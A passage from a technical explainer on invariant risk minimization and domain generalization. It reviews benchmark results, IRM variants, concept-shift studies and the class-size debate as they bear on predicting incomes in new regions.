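3. Keep the model that is most accurate on validation data from the test environment itself. Nobody could do this in practice without labelled data from the new place. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, but it shows what better selection might achieve.

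To limit the advantage the third rule could gain from the test data, they allowed only 20 evaluations on that data per method, one for each combination of settings, and evaluated only the final model of each run. For IRM, each combination included a random λ between 0.1 and 100,000 and a random number of steps, up to 10,000, before the full penalty applied.

The choice of rule decided the result on Colored MNIST. Each of its three environments served in turn as the test environment while the other two served for training. The table gives the accuracy of ERM, then that of IRM, in per cent, and the column headings give the share of test images in which colour disagrees with the label:

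| Selection rule | Test on 10% | Test on 20% | Test on 90% | Average of the three | Average over seven data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 72.7 / 72.0 | 73.2 / 73.2 | 10.0 / 10.1 | 52.0 / 51.8 | 67.0 / 66.0 |
| One environment held out | 46.0 / 49.3 | 46.6 / 49.5 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 34.2 / 36.3 | 63.8 / 62.9 |
| Test environment | 72.3 / 72.7 | 73.1 / 72.8 | 30.0 / 65.2 | 58.5 / 70.2 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

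The 90% column corresponds to the original Colored MNIST experiment. IRM's accuracy is 35 points higher than ERM's when models are selected on test data. Otherwise, both score about 10%, the accuracy of predicting from colour alone. The random search did produce IRM models with about 65% test accuracy. But colour predicts the label better than digit shape does in the training environments, so selecting on validation data from those environments discards these models.

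Holding out an environment fails here for a different reason, which is that with only two training environments, each trial model is trained on just one. The ERM solution is already optimal in that environment, so the IRM constraint has no effect and the trial can't show which λ is best. The colour rule learned in one environment also does well in the other.

In the other two columns, the relationship between colour and label reverses between the training environments. Pooling the environments makes colour nearly useless for prediction, so even ERM learns shape and reaches 73%. But when one environment is held out to choose settings, a model trained on the other learns a colour rule that is usually wrong in the held-out one. It therefore scores worse than a model that has learned nothing, which gets 50%. This probably explains why the chosen settings led to accuracies of 46% to 50%.

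Holding out one region works better for an office with fifty training regions, because the penalty can still compare the other 49. It also takes more computation, since testing 20 settings requires 1,000 trial models, or 200 if the office holds out the regions in ten groups of five. But this method can reveal only the kinds of instability that exist among the training regions. In the worked example, a regression fitted where the noise variance is 10 has an error of 0.99 where the variance is 20, compared with 20 for the invariant rule. Holding out regions would therefore favour the regression that relies on rent, just as ordinary validation does.

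### What DomainBed found

DomainBed's first release compared nine methods on seven sets of images. These were Colored MNIST, rotated digits, and five collections of photographs, drawings and other pictures, grouped by style, source or camera location. For each method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

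Three of the other methods appear often in comparisons with IRM. *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimization) gives more weight to environments with larger errors. *CORAL* makes the means and covariances of the learned features similar across environments. *Adversarial matching* trains a second network to tell from the features which environment a case came from, and trains the features to defeat it. These are their average accuracies over the seven data sets:

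| Method | Selected on training environments | Selected with one held out | Selected on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial matching | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on the four data sets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They suspect that a larger network, random alterations to the training images and careful tuning explain this result, and they acknowledge that other methods might also benefit from these changes.

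IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six data sets, it trails ERM by 1.8 points on average, even when the model is selected using test data. When the model is selected using the training environments instead, IRM trails by one point on average across all seven data sets, mostly because of DomainNet, the largest of them, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

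These averages are weak evidence about concept shift, however. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that on every data set except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to which image. IRM has no particular advantage under such a shift. DomainBed shows that IRM does not generally improve predictions for new environments, but not how well it predicts when p(y|x) changes less drastically than in Colored MNIST.

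Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found two ways in which information about the test environment can leak into such comparisons, one of which is pretraining. The networks start from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and many test environments also consist of photographs. On the Office-Home data set, accuracy was 67.9% when only the last layer was trained and 65.5% when the whole network was. Much of the accuracy must therefore have come from ImageNet rather than the training environments. This leak doesn't affect a model trained from scratch on census data, but it could affect one that starts from pretrained weights to analyse satellite images.

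The other leak comes from using test data to choose settings. For one group of test environments in NICO++, a set of photographs sorted by background, choosing settings separately for each environment raised accuracy by 1.26 points over selection on training data. Choosing one combination of settings for three test environments together raised it by only 0.72 points. Either gain is as large as many of the differences between methods in DomainBed. Yu and colleagues add that researchers can leak the same information without noticing if they use test results to decide which range of settings to search.

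### What the main variants change

*Risk extrapolation*, or REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces IRM's gradient with the errors themselves. It adds the variance of the environments' errors to the training objective:

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta\,\operatorname{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

A related version minimises the largest weighted sum of the errors, with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. With two environments and weights of 2 and −1, the sum represents a hypothetical environment that differs from the first as the first differs from the second. This prepares the model for shifts beyond those in the data.

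REx suits problems in which an invariant predictor has the same error everywhere. In the worked example, the invariant rule's error is twice as large in one region as in the other, because incomes are noisier there, while the ERM rule's errors are much smaller and nearly equal. Both terms of the objective are therefore lower for the ERM rule, whatever the value of β. This problem wouldn't arise if incomes were equally predictable in every region, but an office can't assume that they are. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list a published average of 71.1% for REx on PACS, a data set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their own ERM models reached 85.7%, partly because they used a larger network.

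The *information bottleneck* version of IRM adds a penalty on how much information the representation keeps about the inputs. If two representations satisfy the IRM constraint and predict equally well in training, this version selects the one that keeps less. This can remove a spurious feature that the invariance penalty fails to remove, if the feature adds nothing to the prediction. It will not reliably remove rent from an income model, because rent improves predictions in the training regions.

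Other variants, such as the game between classifiers and Lin's Bayesian IRM, keep the invariance condition but aim to enforce it better. Sparse IRM removes connections from a large network so that it memorises less, and Pareto IRM is designed to balance the objectives of ERM, IRMv1 and REx.

#### Letting training set the penalty weight

The second network that Wang and colleagues train to set λ is meant to remove the choice altogether. If $\bar R$ is the average error over the environments and $\bar g$ the average absolute size of the gradient that IRMv1 would square, their objective is

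$$\min_\Phi\Big\{\bar R(\Phi) + \max_\Psi\, \lambda(\Psi,\Phi)\,\bar g(\Phi)^2\Big\}$$

Here $\Psi$ stands for the parameters of the second network, which takes the main model's parameters as its input.

Wang and colleagues tested this on recognising smiles in photographs of celebrities, with smiling artificially correlated with gender. Average accuracy over the test environments was 76.3% for IRM, 77.5% for the absolute-size penalty with a fixed weight, and 79.5% with the learned weight. The main comparisons do not include ERM, so they show an improvement on IRM but not whether either method was more accurate than ERM.

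Learning the weight doesn't really remove the need for tuning either. The penalty is never negative, so a larger λ never lowers the objective, and the inner maximisation has a solution only because Wang and colleagues assume limits on the parameters. λ therefore depends partly on those limits, the learning rates and the length of training. The convergence theorem doesn't show that training reaches a good solution. It uses steps of length $1/k^p$ with $p > 1$, which add up to a finite distance, at most 1.64 when $p = 2$, so the parameters must settle somewhere whether or not they are near a good solution.

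#### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis apply the idea of REx to the IRM penalty. This requires a penalty that is an average over cases, so they square the gradient of each case's loss $\ell$ before averaging:

$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\,\ell(w\cdot\Phi(X),Y)\big|^2\Big]$$

Of their two versions, one adds up the $J_e$ and includes $\gamma$ times their variance. The other gives extra weight to the environment with the largest $J_e$. For $m$ environments and a negative number $\alpha_{min}$, its penalty is

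$$(1 - m\,\alpha_{min})\max_e J_e(\Phi) + \alpha_{min}\sum_e J_e(\Phi)$$

With two environments and $\alpha_{min} = -1$, this is twice the larger penalty minus the smaller one.

When the gradients are squared case by case, $J_e$ is not zero for an invariant predictor unless it predicts perfectly. In the worked example, the $J_e$ add up to about 221 for the ERM rule and 2,000 for the invariant rule, whose larger errors make the individual gradients larger. The extra weight on the worst environment and the variance term both widen the difference, so the invariant rule would not score better than the ERM rule under either version, at any λ. Noisy incomes could cause the same problem for an office.

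In Yoshida and Slavakis's own simulations, where the outcome noise was the same in every environment, the new penalties usually helped. With training noise levels of 0.2 and 1, the version based on the largest $J_e$ had 72% less error than IRMv1 on the causal coefficients and 56% less on the anti-causal ones.

Their 2025 comparison on images also includes ERM and two earlier variants. One of these, BLOC-IRM, comes from "What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation" and solves the two-level problem more directly. The table gives accuracy in the test environment:

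| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST | PACS, art paintings | VLCS, SUN09 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1 with variance term | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1 with largest penalty | 66.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% | 59.0% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.7% |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 51.2% |

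The pattern is the same as in DomainBed. Every version of IRM far outperforms ERM on the coloured images, where Yoshida and Slavakis used test data to select models. For the other two datasets, they selected models using data from the training environments, and no version beats ERM by more than 1.3 points.

The ERM baseline was also weak. The paper reports a search only for the settings of its new penalties, and its network was smaller than DomainBed's. DomainBed's ERM, trained on the same kinds of images, reached 88.1% on the same art paintings and 72.2% on the same SUN09 photographs. These scores are 11 and 14 points higher than the paper's ERM results, and both differences are much larger than any gain from IRM on these images. An office should therefore improve its ordinary model before it tries a variant of IRM.

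IRM's probabilities were no more reliable than ERM's on these images either. The *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, was slightly higher for IRMv1 than for ERM on PACS (14.7 against 12.8 points) and VLCS (22.8 against 22.1). On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reduced this error from 57.9 to 10.4 points.

### Text with several kinds of shortcut

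IRM's clearest recent successes are in text classification. Grunenwald and colleagues planted *shortcuts*, meaning spurious features that make the task easier, in three collections of texts. The tasks were to tell helpful from unhelpful Amazon book reviews, to sort AG News articles into four topics, and to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions in IMDB, a film database. The shortcuts arose in three ways:

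- The label determined a word, such as "moon" or "sun", which the researchers inserted throughout the text. The word agreed with the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test environment.
- A hidden factor affected both the label and an inserted feature. The feature misreported the hidden factor in 1% and 10% of training texts, and in all test texts.
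- The researchers kept texts selectively, so that some existing feature matched the label in 70% and 90% of training texts, and in no test texts.

All the models used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. Training changed only a linear last layer, so ERM and IRMv1 had exactly the same model to work with. The table gives the test accuracy of ERM, then that of IRM, in per cent:

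| Origin of the shortcut | Amazon reviews | AG News | IMDB plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection of texts | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM outperformed ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but did worse in all nine on new texts from the training environments, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Two environments were enough even though the model had 768 coefficients. This fits the idea that the number of environments needed depends on how many independent ways the spurious links can vary, since each experiment varied them in only one way. IRM's test accuracy tended to rise as the researchers made the two environments more different.

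The main weakness of this evidence is that Grunenwald and colleagues tried λ values of 50, 75, 100 and 125, and chose 100 by its accuracy in the test environment. The results of that search are also less favourable to IRM than the main results. For shortcuts with a hidden common cause, ERM beat IRM at every λ, on all three collections and at all four levels of random label errors. On Amazon reviews with 20% label errors, ERM scored 75.2% and IRM with λ = 100 scored 72.3%. The search averaged over different strengths of shortcut, which may explain the contrast with the table above, but IRM's advantage for this kind of shortcut evidently depends on the details of the experiment.

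IRM could also score lower than ERM when the genuine signal was strong. On AG News with no label errors and a word determined by the label, IRM with λ = 100 scored 73.3% in the search, while ERM scored 80.7%.

Every class was equally common in all environments, which matters for social data. Grunenwald and colleagues explain that if the features are effects of the outcome, label shift changes p(y|x) even when each outcome produces the features in the same way everywhere. Suppose a feature is present in 80% of households that receive food stamps and 20% of those that do not. In a place where 10% of all households receive food stamps, 31% of households with the feature receive them. In a place where 20% of all households receive them, the share is 50%. No single classifier is optimal in both places, so IRM may discard a feature that would be useful after a simple correction for the local rate.

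#### Less artificial shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues also used Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 short biographies in which gender and profession are correlated. They formed ten pairs of one typically male and one typically female profession, and trained models to tell the professions in each pair apart. They resampled the data so that the person's gender matched the profession's typical gender in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link completely in the test data. They also introduced errors into 25% of the labels.

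IRM raised average test accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% and did better than ERM for every pair. Its average gain was 43.9 points for the five pairs with the most similar professions and 26.9 points for the five least similar. In the least similar pairs, the text distinguishes the professions well. Results varied a lot between pairs. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common professions. For DJs and paralegals, the gain of 6.6 points had a standard deviation of 13.2.

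The association with gender occurs naturally in these texts, but the environments and the reversal do not. A further experiment shows how much the result depends on such a reversal. It added actors' names to film reviews, Morgan Freeman's mostly to positive ones and Adam Sandler's mostly to negative ones. These are the accuracies in three versions of the test:

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
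|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM relied much less on the names, but it was also less accurate on reviews without them, so the penalty also removed some useful information. Based on these figures, IRM would be more accurate than ERM on reviews with an added name only if the name were misleading in more than about 60% of them. With λ = 10, IRM's accuracy over all three versions was 74.5%, close to ERM's 73.9%. If the link between rent and income weakens from one region to the next but rarely reverses, ERM could similarly be more accurate for an office.

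Earlier tests on text gave similar results. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Koh and colleagues (2021) found no consistent advantage for IRM in WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts that includes text. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when they constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

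### Predicting vibrations in new wells

An industrial application is closer to the office's task because its environments are real places. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (January 2026), Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues predicted stick-slip, a damaging vibration in which a drill bit repeatedly stops and then spins too fast. Measuring it underground is expensive, so they estimated it from a minute of surface readings, such as torque, flow rate and the weight on the bit. The outcome was the difference between the bit's highest and lowest speeds, divided by its average speed. Each well was an environment, and the test wells were not used in training.

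IRM improved performance over the baseline model by 8%, and adversarial matching improved it by 10%. Detection of severe events rose from 20% with the baseline to 60%. Both methods helped in real environments, where no one had planted or reversed a spurious correlation.

It is less clear that invariance in IRM's sense was the reason. Adversarial matching did slightly better, and it is usually justified by assuming that readings relate to vibration in the same way in every well and only the distribution of readings changes. Yahia and colleagues argue that this assumption is plausible because drilling uses standard tools and surface torque is known to reflect stick-slip. No such physical laws tie incomes to rents or occupations, and forcing the features of rich and poor regions to have the same distribution could remove real differences in income.

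Fine-tuning a trained model on a small amount of labelled data from the new well improved the predictions further. An office could do the same with a small income survey in the new region, which would also provide valid test data for choosing λ.

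## Checking whether the relation to the outcome holds from place to place

IRM needs some relation between inputs and outcome that stays the same from place to place, though it does not need a causal graph. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* states this as the assumption that, for some representation, the expected outcome given the features and the variance around it are equal in every environment. The variance condition is stricter than in the 2019 paper, and schooling fails it in the worked example.

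Whether such a relation exists depends on why the regions differ. An office that does not know the causal structure has to consider at least four explanations, and IRM helps with only some of them.

### Only the inputs shift

Suppose one region has more pensioners than another, but people of the same age, schooling and occupation have the same expected income in both. The expected outcome given all the inputs is then already invariant, so ERM and IRM are looking for the same rule. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues compared how much data each method needs to find it. For a choice among $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate models, the following numbers of cases are enough to bring the error within $\nu$ of the lowest possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

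$$n_{ERM} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{IRM} = \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible loss, $L'$ is the largest possible gradient with respect to the multiplier, and $\epsilon$ is the penalty this version of IRM allows. With a million candidate models and $\delta = 0.05$, the first expression for IRM is only 4% larger than the one for ERM. The second expression does not grow with the number of candidate models, so it matters less when there are many candidates.

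Ahuja, Wang and colleagues also built a version of Colored MNIST with this kind of shift. They kept the labels free of errors and selected images so that colour matched the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% of test cases. Once the shape is known, colour gives no further information about the label. ERM and IRM had similar test errors for training sets of 1,000 to 60,000 images.

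The theorem assumes that the candidate models include the correct rule. Income tends to rise with age and fall after retirement, so a straight line fitted to income against age slopes upward in a young region and may slope downward in a region of pensioners. A linear version of IRM would treat age as unstable even though its relation to income is the same in both regions, and a more flexible model is needed to fix this.

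### An effect of the outcome behaves differently

The relation between rent and income, for example, varies with the local housing market. IRM's inventors designed it for this kind of problem, and in theory it does better than ERM here. For linear models, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues proved that ERM keeps using such a feature no matter how much data it has, while their version of IRM can get as close as desired to the correct coefficients.

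However, the number of cases that guarantees a squared distance of at most $\epsilon$ from the correct coefficients grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many cases. If the outcome is a polynomial of degree $p$ in the stable variables, the number of environments in the theorem grows as $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For the 284 census columns and a quadratic relation, $n^2$ is about 80,000.

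### A cause is missing from the data

Survey data rarely record everything that affects the outcome. Two households with the same income and number of children may differ in whether they receive food stamps because their states set different eligibility limits. Local prices, labour demand and family background can have similar effects on other outcomes.

IRM can help if the missing cause also affects a recorded feature, because that feature then becomes a stand-in whose reliability varies from place to place. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues made another version of Colored MNIST in which colour depended on whether they had flipped the label, instead of on the label itself. IRM's test error was 45% and ERM's was 70%. Guessing gives 50%, so IRM had learned to ignore most of the misleading signal but had learned little else. They suggest that spurious correlations from a hidden cause are harder to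 remove and may take more data.

IRM cannot help if the missing cause only makes the outcome higher in one region than in another. Suppose strong demand for labour raises every income in region A by one unit, and weak demand lowers every income in region B by one unit. Schooling has the same distribution and the same effect in both regions. Households with equal schooling then earn two units more in A than in B, so no representation of schooling satisfies the ideal constraint. Discarding schooling does not satisfy it either, because the average incomes differ.

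IRMv1 does not detect the problem if schooling and income are measured from their pooled averages. The ERM rule's predictions are one unit too low for everyone in A and one unit too high for everyone in B. Multiplying them by a common factor would not reduce the error in either region, so the rule's penalty is zero, and IRMv1 returns the ERM rule for every $\lambda$. Only more information, such as a regional wage index or the state's eligibility limit, would improve the predictions.

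Nastl and Hardt point out in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that the theory behind causal prediction rules out this case by assuming that the inputs include every causal parent of the outcome and that new places differ only through interventions on the features. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold in the health, education and benefit data they studied.

### The causal effect itself differs

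A year of schooling may raise income more in one region than in another. The definition of a valid intervention rules this out. To see what IRM does in this case, suppose one input $X$ has mean zero and variance 1, and its effect on the outcome is 1 in region A and 2 in region B. The noise is the same in both. The predictor is $vX$, so apart from the noise its mean squared errors are $(v-1)^2$ in A and $(v-2)^2$ in B. ERM minimises their sum by choosing $v = 1.5$.

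The gradients with respect to the multiplier are $2v(v-1)$ in A and $2v(v-2)$ in B. Their squares add up to $4v^2(2v^2-6v+5)$, and the last factor is also the sum of the two errors. IRMv1 therefore minimises

$$(2v^2 - 6v + 5)(1 + 4\lambda v^2)$$

plus a constant for the noise. These are the solutions:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Best weight $v$ | Sum of errors, apart from noise |
|---|---|---|
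| 0 (ERM) | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.31 or 0.19 | 0.57 or 3.93 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 4.52 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 4.91 |
| No upper limit | 0 | 5.00 |

At $\lambda = 1$ there are two equally good solutions. Below that value, IRMv1 uses the input much as ERM does. Above it, the solution near zero is better, so the model discards a real cause of the outcome. The ideal objective also discards it, because the best multiplier for $X$ is 1 in A and 2 in B, and no rescaling can make them equal. Neither a better penalty nor more regions would therefore help.

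The other solution remains a local minimum above $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda = 10$, it is at 1.26, and gradient descent that starts from the ERM weight of 1.5 will stop there. An office that delays the penalty, as is common, could therefore get a very different model than an office that applies it from the start, even with the same data and $\lambda$.

Discarding the input adds substantial error in a region like the two in the training data. If the effect in a new region is 1.5, the ERM rule has no error beyond the noise, while the rule for $\lambda = 2$ has an extra error of 2.0. The $\lambda = 2$ rule has lower error than the ERM rule only where the effect is below about 0.79. Ignoring the input would be cautious if its effect were as likely to be negative as positive, but this is unlikely for schooling and income.

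An effect can also differ between regions because the model leaves out a cause. Suppose demand for educated workers, $D$, is 1 in A and 2 in B, and this explains why the effect of $X$ differs. The product $DX$ then has a coefficient of 1 in both regions, and IRM can keep it. But with only two regions, any variable that is twice as large in B would fit equally well, so it takes many regions to tell whether demand is the right explanation.

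### How often the relation changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of the performance that models lose in real new settings is due to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Three of the five data sets in their test suite, WhyShift, come from US census surveys and cover income, public health insurance and moving home. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi trips. They compared 22 algorithms, each with 200 combinations of settings, and analysed the losses using XGBoost, a method based on decision trees.

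To divide a loss into covariate and concept shift, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It compares the old and new places on a *shared distribution* of inputs, which gives weight only to kinds of cases that occur in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of the inputs in the old and new places, the shared density is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

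A classifier learns to predict which place each case came from, and its probabilities determine the weights. A household from California gets more weight if the classifier gives it a higher probability of coming from Puerto Rico.

Suppose that 80% of households in the old region are urban and 20% are rural, and that the new region has the opposite mix. The model's error rate for urban households is 10% in both regions. For rural households it is 20% in the old region and 30% in the new one. The shared distribution is half urban and half rural, and the calculation goes through it in steps:

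| Mix of households | Error rates | Average error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old region | Old region | 12% | |
| Shared | Old region | 15% | 3 points, covariate shift |
| Shared | New region | 20% | 5 points, concept shift |
| New region | New region | 26% | 6 points, covariate shift |

Of the 14-point loss, covariate shift accounts for nine points and concept shift for five. Liu and colleagues give these results for real moves and for one artificial shift:

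| Move | Outcome | Loss of accuracy | Share from concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above 50,000 dollars | 10.3 points | 89% |
| California to South Dakota | Income above 50,000 dollars | 9.9 points | 65% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moving home | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% |
| California to Oregon | Traffic accidents | 21.6 points | 60% |
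| New York to Bogotá | Taxi trips | 16.1 points | 100% |
| 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Mostly younger to mostly older Californians (artificial) | Income above 50,000 dollars | 11.2 points | 0% |

Liu and colleagues also examined 169 pairs of places in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. Concept shift accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%, and for over 60% of the loss in 70.2%. A revision from August 2025 covers eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. They again found concept shift to be the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

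These shares describe large losses and may not apply to small ones, such as the 1.25-point loss for income in the TableShift benchmark. The 169 pairs also include cities and traffic data, so the 87.2% figure is not specific to US states. The concept-shift part measures a change in the model's error, which can rise only because the outcome is harder to predict. If rural incomes in the example are more erratic in the new region, the old rule may still be the best one.

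For this reason, Liu and colleagues also report *relative regret*, the percentage by which the transferred model's error exceeds that of the best model trained in the new place. Relative regret was small in five comparisons between demographic groups that researchers had often used as benchmarks, so those benchmarks provide little information about concept shift.

Strong concept shift also makes it harder to choose a model. Across all the algorithms and settings, accuracy in the old place explained 84% of the variation in accuracy in the new place for the artificial age shift, but only 19% for the move from California to Puerto Rico. Accuracy in California was therefore a poor guide to which model would work best in Puerto Rico.

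Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because the tables lack important variables. Their case study of Puerto Rico supports this. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4% with the original inputs, but only from 81.8% to 79.7% when they added a column for ability to speak English. That one missing column accounted for most of the apparent change in the relation between people's characteristics and their incomes. IRM could not have supplied it, because a representation can only use information that is in the inputs.

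### The dispute over general causal relations

Missing variables are also central to a debate about whether social causes have the same effects everywhere. The usual example is class size. In the 1980s, Tennessee's Project STAR experiment randomly assigned pupils in 79 schools to classes of 13–17 or 22–25. Von Hippel and Wagner report in *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?* that the small classes raised test scores by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations. Brookings, a US research institute, puts the gain at about three months of schooling. In 1996 California cut its classes for the youngest pupils from about 30 to 20 and did not see comparable gains.

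In *Will Your Policy Work?*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright concludes that an experiment shows only that a policy worked where it was tested. Small classes produce the expected improvement only when all their *support factors* are present, such as enough good teachers and suitable rooms. Tennessee had these, while California suddenly needed 18,400 more teachers and took rooms away from other useful activities. In Cartwright's view, California needed a causal model of its own schools rather than more experiments elsewhere.

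Joyce and Cartwright, in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*, argue that the causal claims that hold widely in education tend to be too abstract to guide practice. One example is that children learn better when well nourished and secure. This matters for IRM because survey variables describe particular circumstances, and an invariant relation may hold only between broader conditions that nobody measured.

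The California evidence is less clear than its role in the debate suggests. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, compared grades and years within the same schools. With teacher characteristics and other factors held constant, ten fewer pupils per class raised scores by 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher instead of one with at least two years' experience lowered scores by 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.07 in reading.

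Jepsen and Rivkin themselves say that the influx of new teachers offset part of the benefit of smaller classes, although von Hippel and Wagner write that it cancelled the benefit. Jepsen and Rivkin estimate that inexperience alone would cancel the average gain only if nearly every class replaced an experienced teacher with a first-year one. Smaller classes therefore helped in both states, but the sizes of the effects are hard to compare because Jepsen and Rivkin measure theirs against the spread of school averages, which is narrower than the spread of individual pupils' scores.

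A missing variable therefore explains the class-size findings at least as well as a changed effect does. A data set without teacher experience would show a weaker relation between class size and scores in California, and adding that variable might make the relation more similar in both states. This explanation fits Florida less well, because class-size reductions there also produced no gains, and von Hippel and Wagner report that inexperienced teachers do not seem to have been the reason. They also studied a later Tennessee programme that gave the 17 poorest districts money for smaller classes. Test scores did not rise, but class sizes may not have fallen, so the result is weak evidence on whether the effect of small classes changed.

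In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, defends the search for invariance. The essay is mainly about language models, but its argument is general. A relation that holds in only one setting may reflect how someone collected the data, while one that holds across many settings is a better guide to action in a new one. Lopez-Paz advises, "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations." For class size, this could mean asking about small classes with experienced teachers and adequate rooms.

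Lopez-Paz follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating invariance as a matter of degree, so a relation can be stable under some changes but not others. Lopez-Paz also quotes the philosopher Federica Russo's view that social science has no "golden recipe" for choosing the environments in which to test a relation, and acknowledges that evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM was limited.

Both sides accept that a causal relation has a limited range, but they disagree about how to find that range. Cartwright would study the new place in detail, while IRM compares the places already in the data. Cartwright's position is stronger for social prediction unless the training regions vary in the relevant support factors. For example, if every training region has plenty of experienced teachers, comparing those regions cannot show what happens without such teachers.

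### Checks to run before using IRM

An office can test how stable its relations are in the regions where it has outcomes. The patterns to look for follow from the simple examples above:

| What differs between regions | Models fitted separately by region | Pooled model, at equal predicted incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs | The same rule everywhere | The same average income |
| The relation of rent to income | Different weights, which agree once the model leaves out rent | Almost no gap |
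| An unrecorded cause that raises all incomes | The same slopes but different intercepts | A constant gap |
| The effect of schooling | Different slopes, even without rent | A gap that grows towards high and low predictions |

Real regions will usually show a mixture of these patterns.

#### Separate fits

Fitting a separate model to each region can show whether the regions differ enough for IRM and how they differ. The office can compare the models' predictions for the same households or, with linear models, their coefficients. If these differ, it should refit the models without the columns that might be effects of the outcome. In the rent example, the coefficients on schooling then agree. When coefficients agree like this, a large IRM penalty might help. If the coefficients on likely causes still differ, the penalty may discard those causes.

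Slopes can differ between regions even when the causal effect is the same. An unrecorded cause that is more strongly correlated with schooling in one region would produce a difference, and sampling error can too. If the noise variance is 10 and the input has variance 1, a difference of 1 between two slopes is about seven standard errors with 1,000 households per region. A difference of 0.1 takes about 8,000 households per region to reach two standard errors. With dozens of columns and regions, some differences of two standard errors will occur by chance.

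Liu and colleagues' method helps find which households account for a difference between places. They fit one model per place, weighting the cases towards the shared distribution so that differences in the mix of households do not distort the comparison. A small decision tree then learns where the two models disagree. For California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified graduates who worked roughly full-time in fields such as management, business and education. An office could then look for a missing variable that matters for this group. The method needs outcomes from both places, so it can compare training regions but cannot be applied to a region without income data.

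#### Calibration by region

The office can check the final model with the same calibration comparison as for predicted probabilities, using the predicted and actual incomes of held-out households. In the example with a changed effect, ERM predicts $1.5X$. Households with a predicted income of 3 units above the average are actually 2 units above it in region A and 4 in region B.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere. The ERM rule in the rent example passes almost perfectly, yet it fails badly when rent stops following income. A model that predicts the same income for everyone also passes if the places have the same average income. The office should also look at separate fits and repeat the calibration check within groups such as renters or graduates, where errors in opposite directions are less likely to cancel.

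#### Leaving one region out

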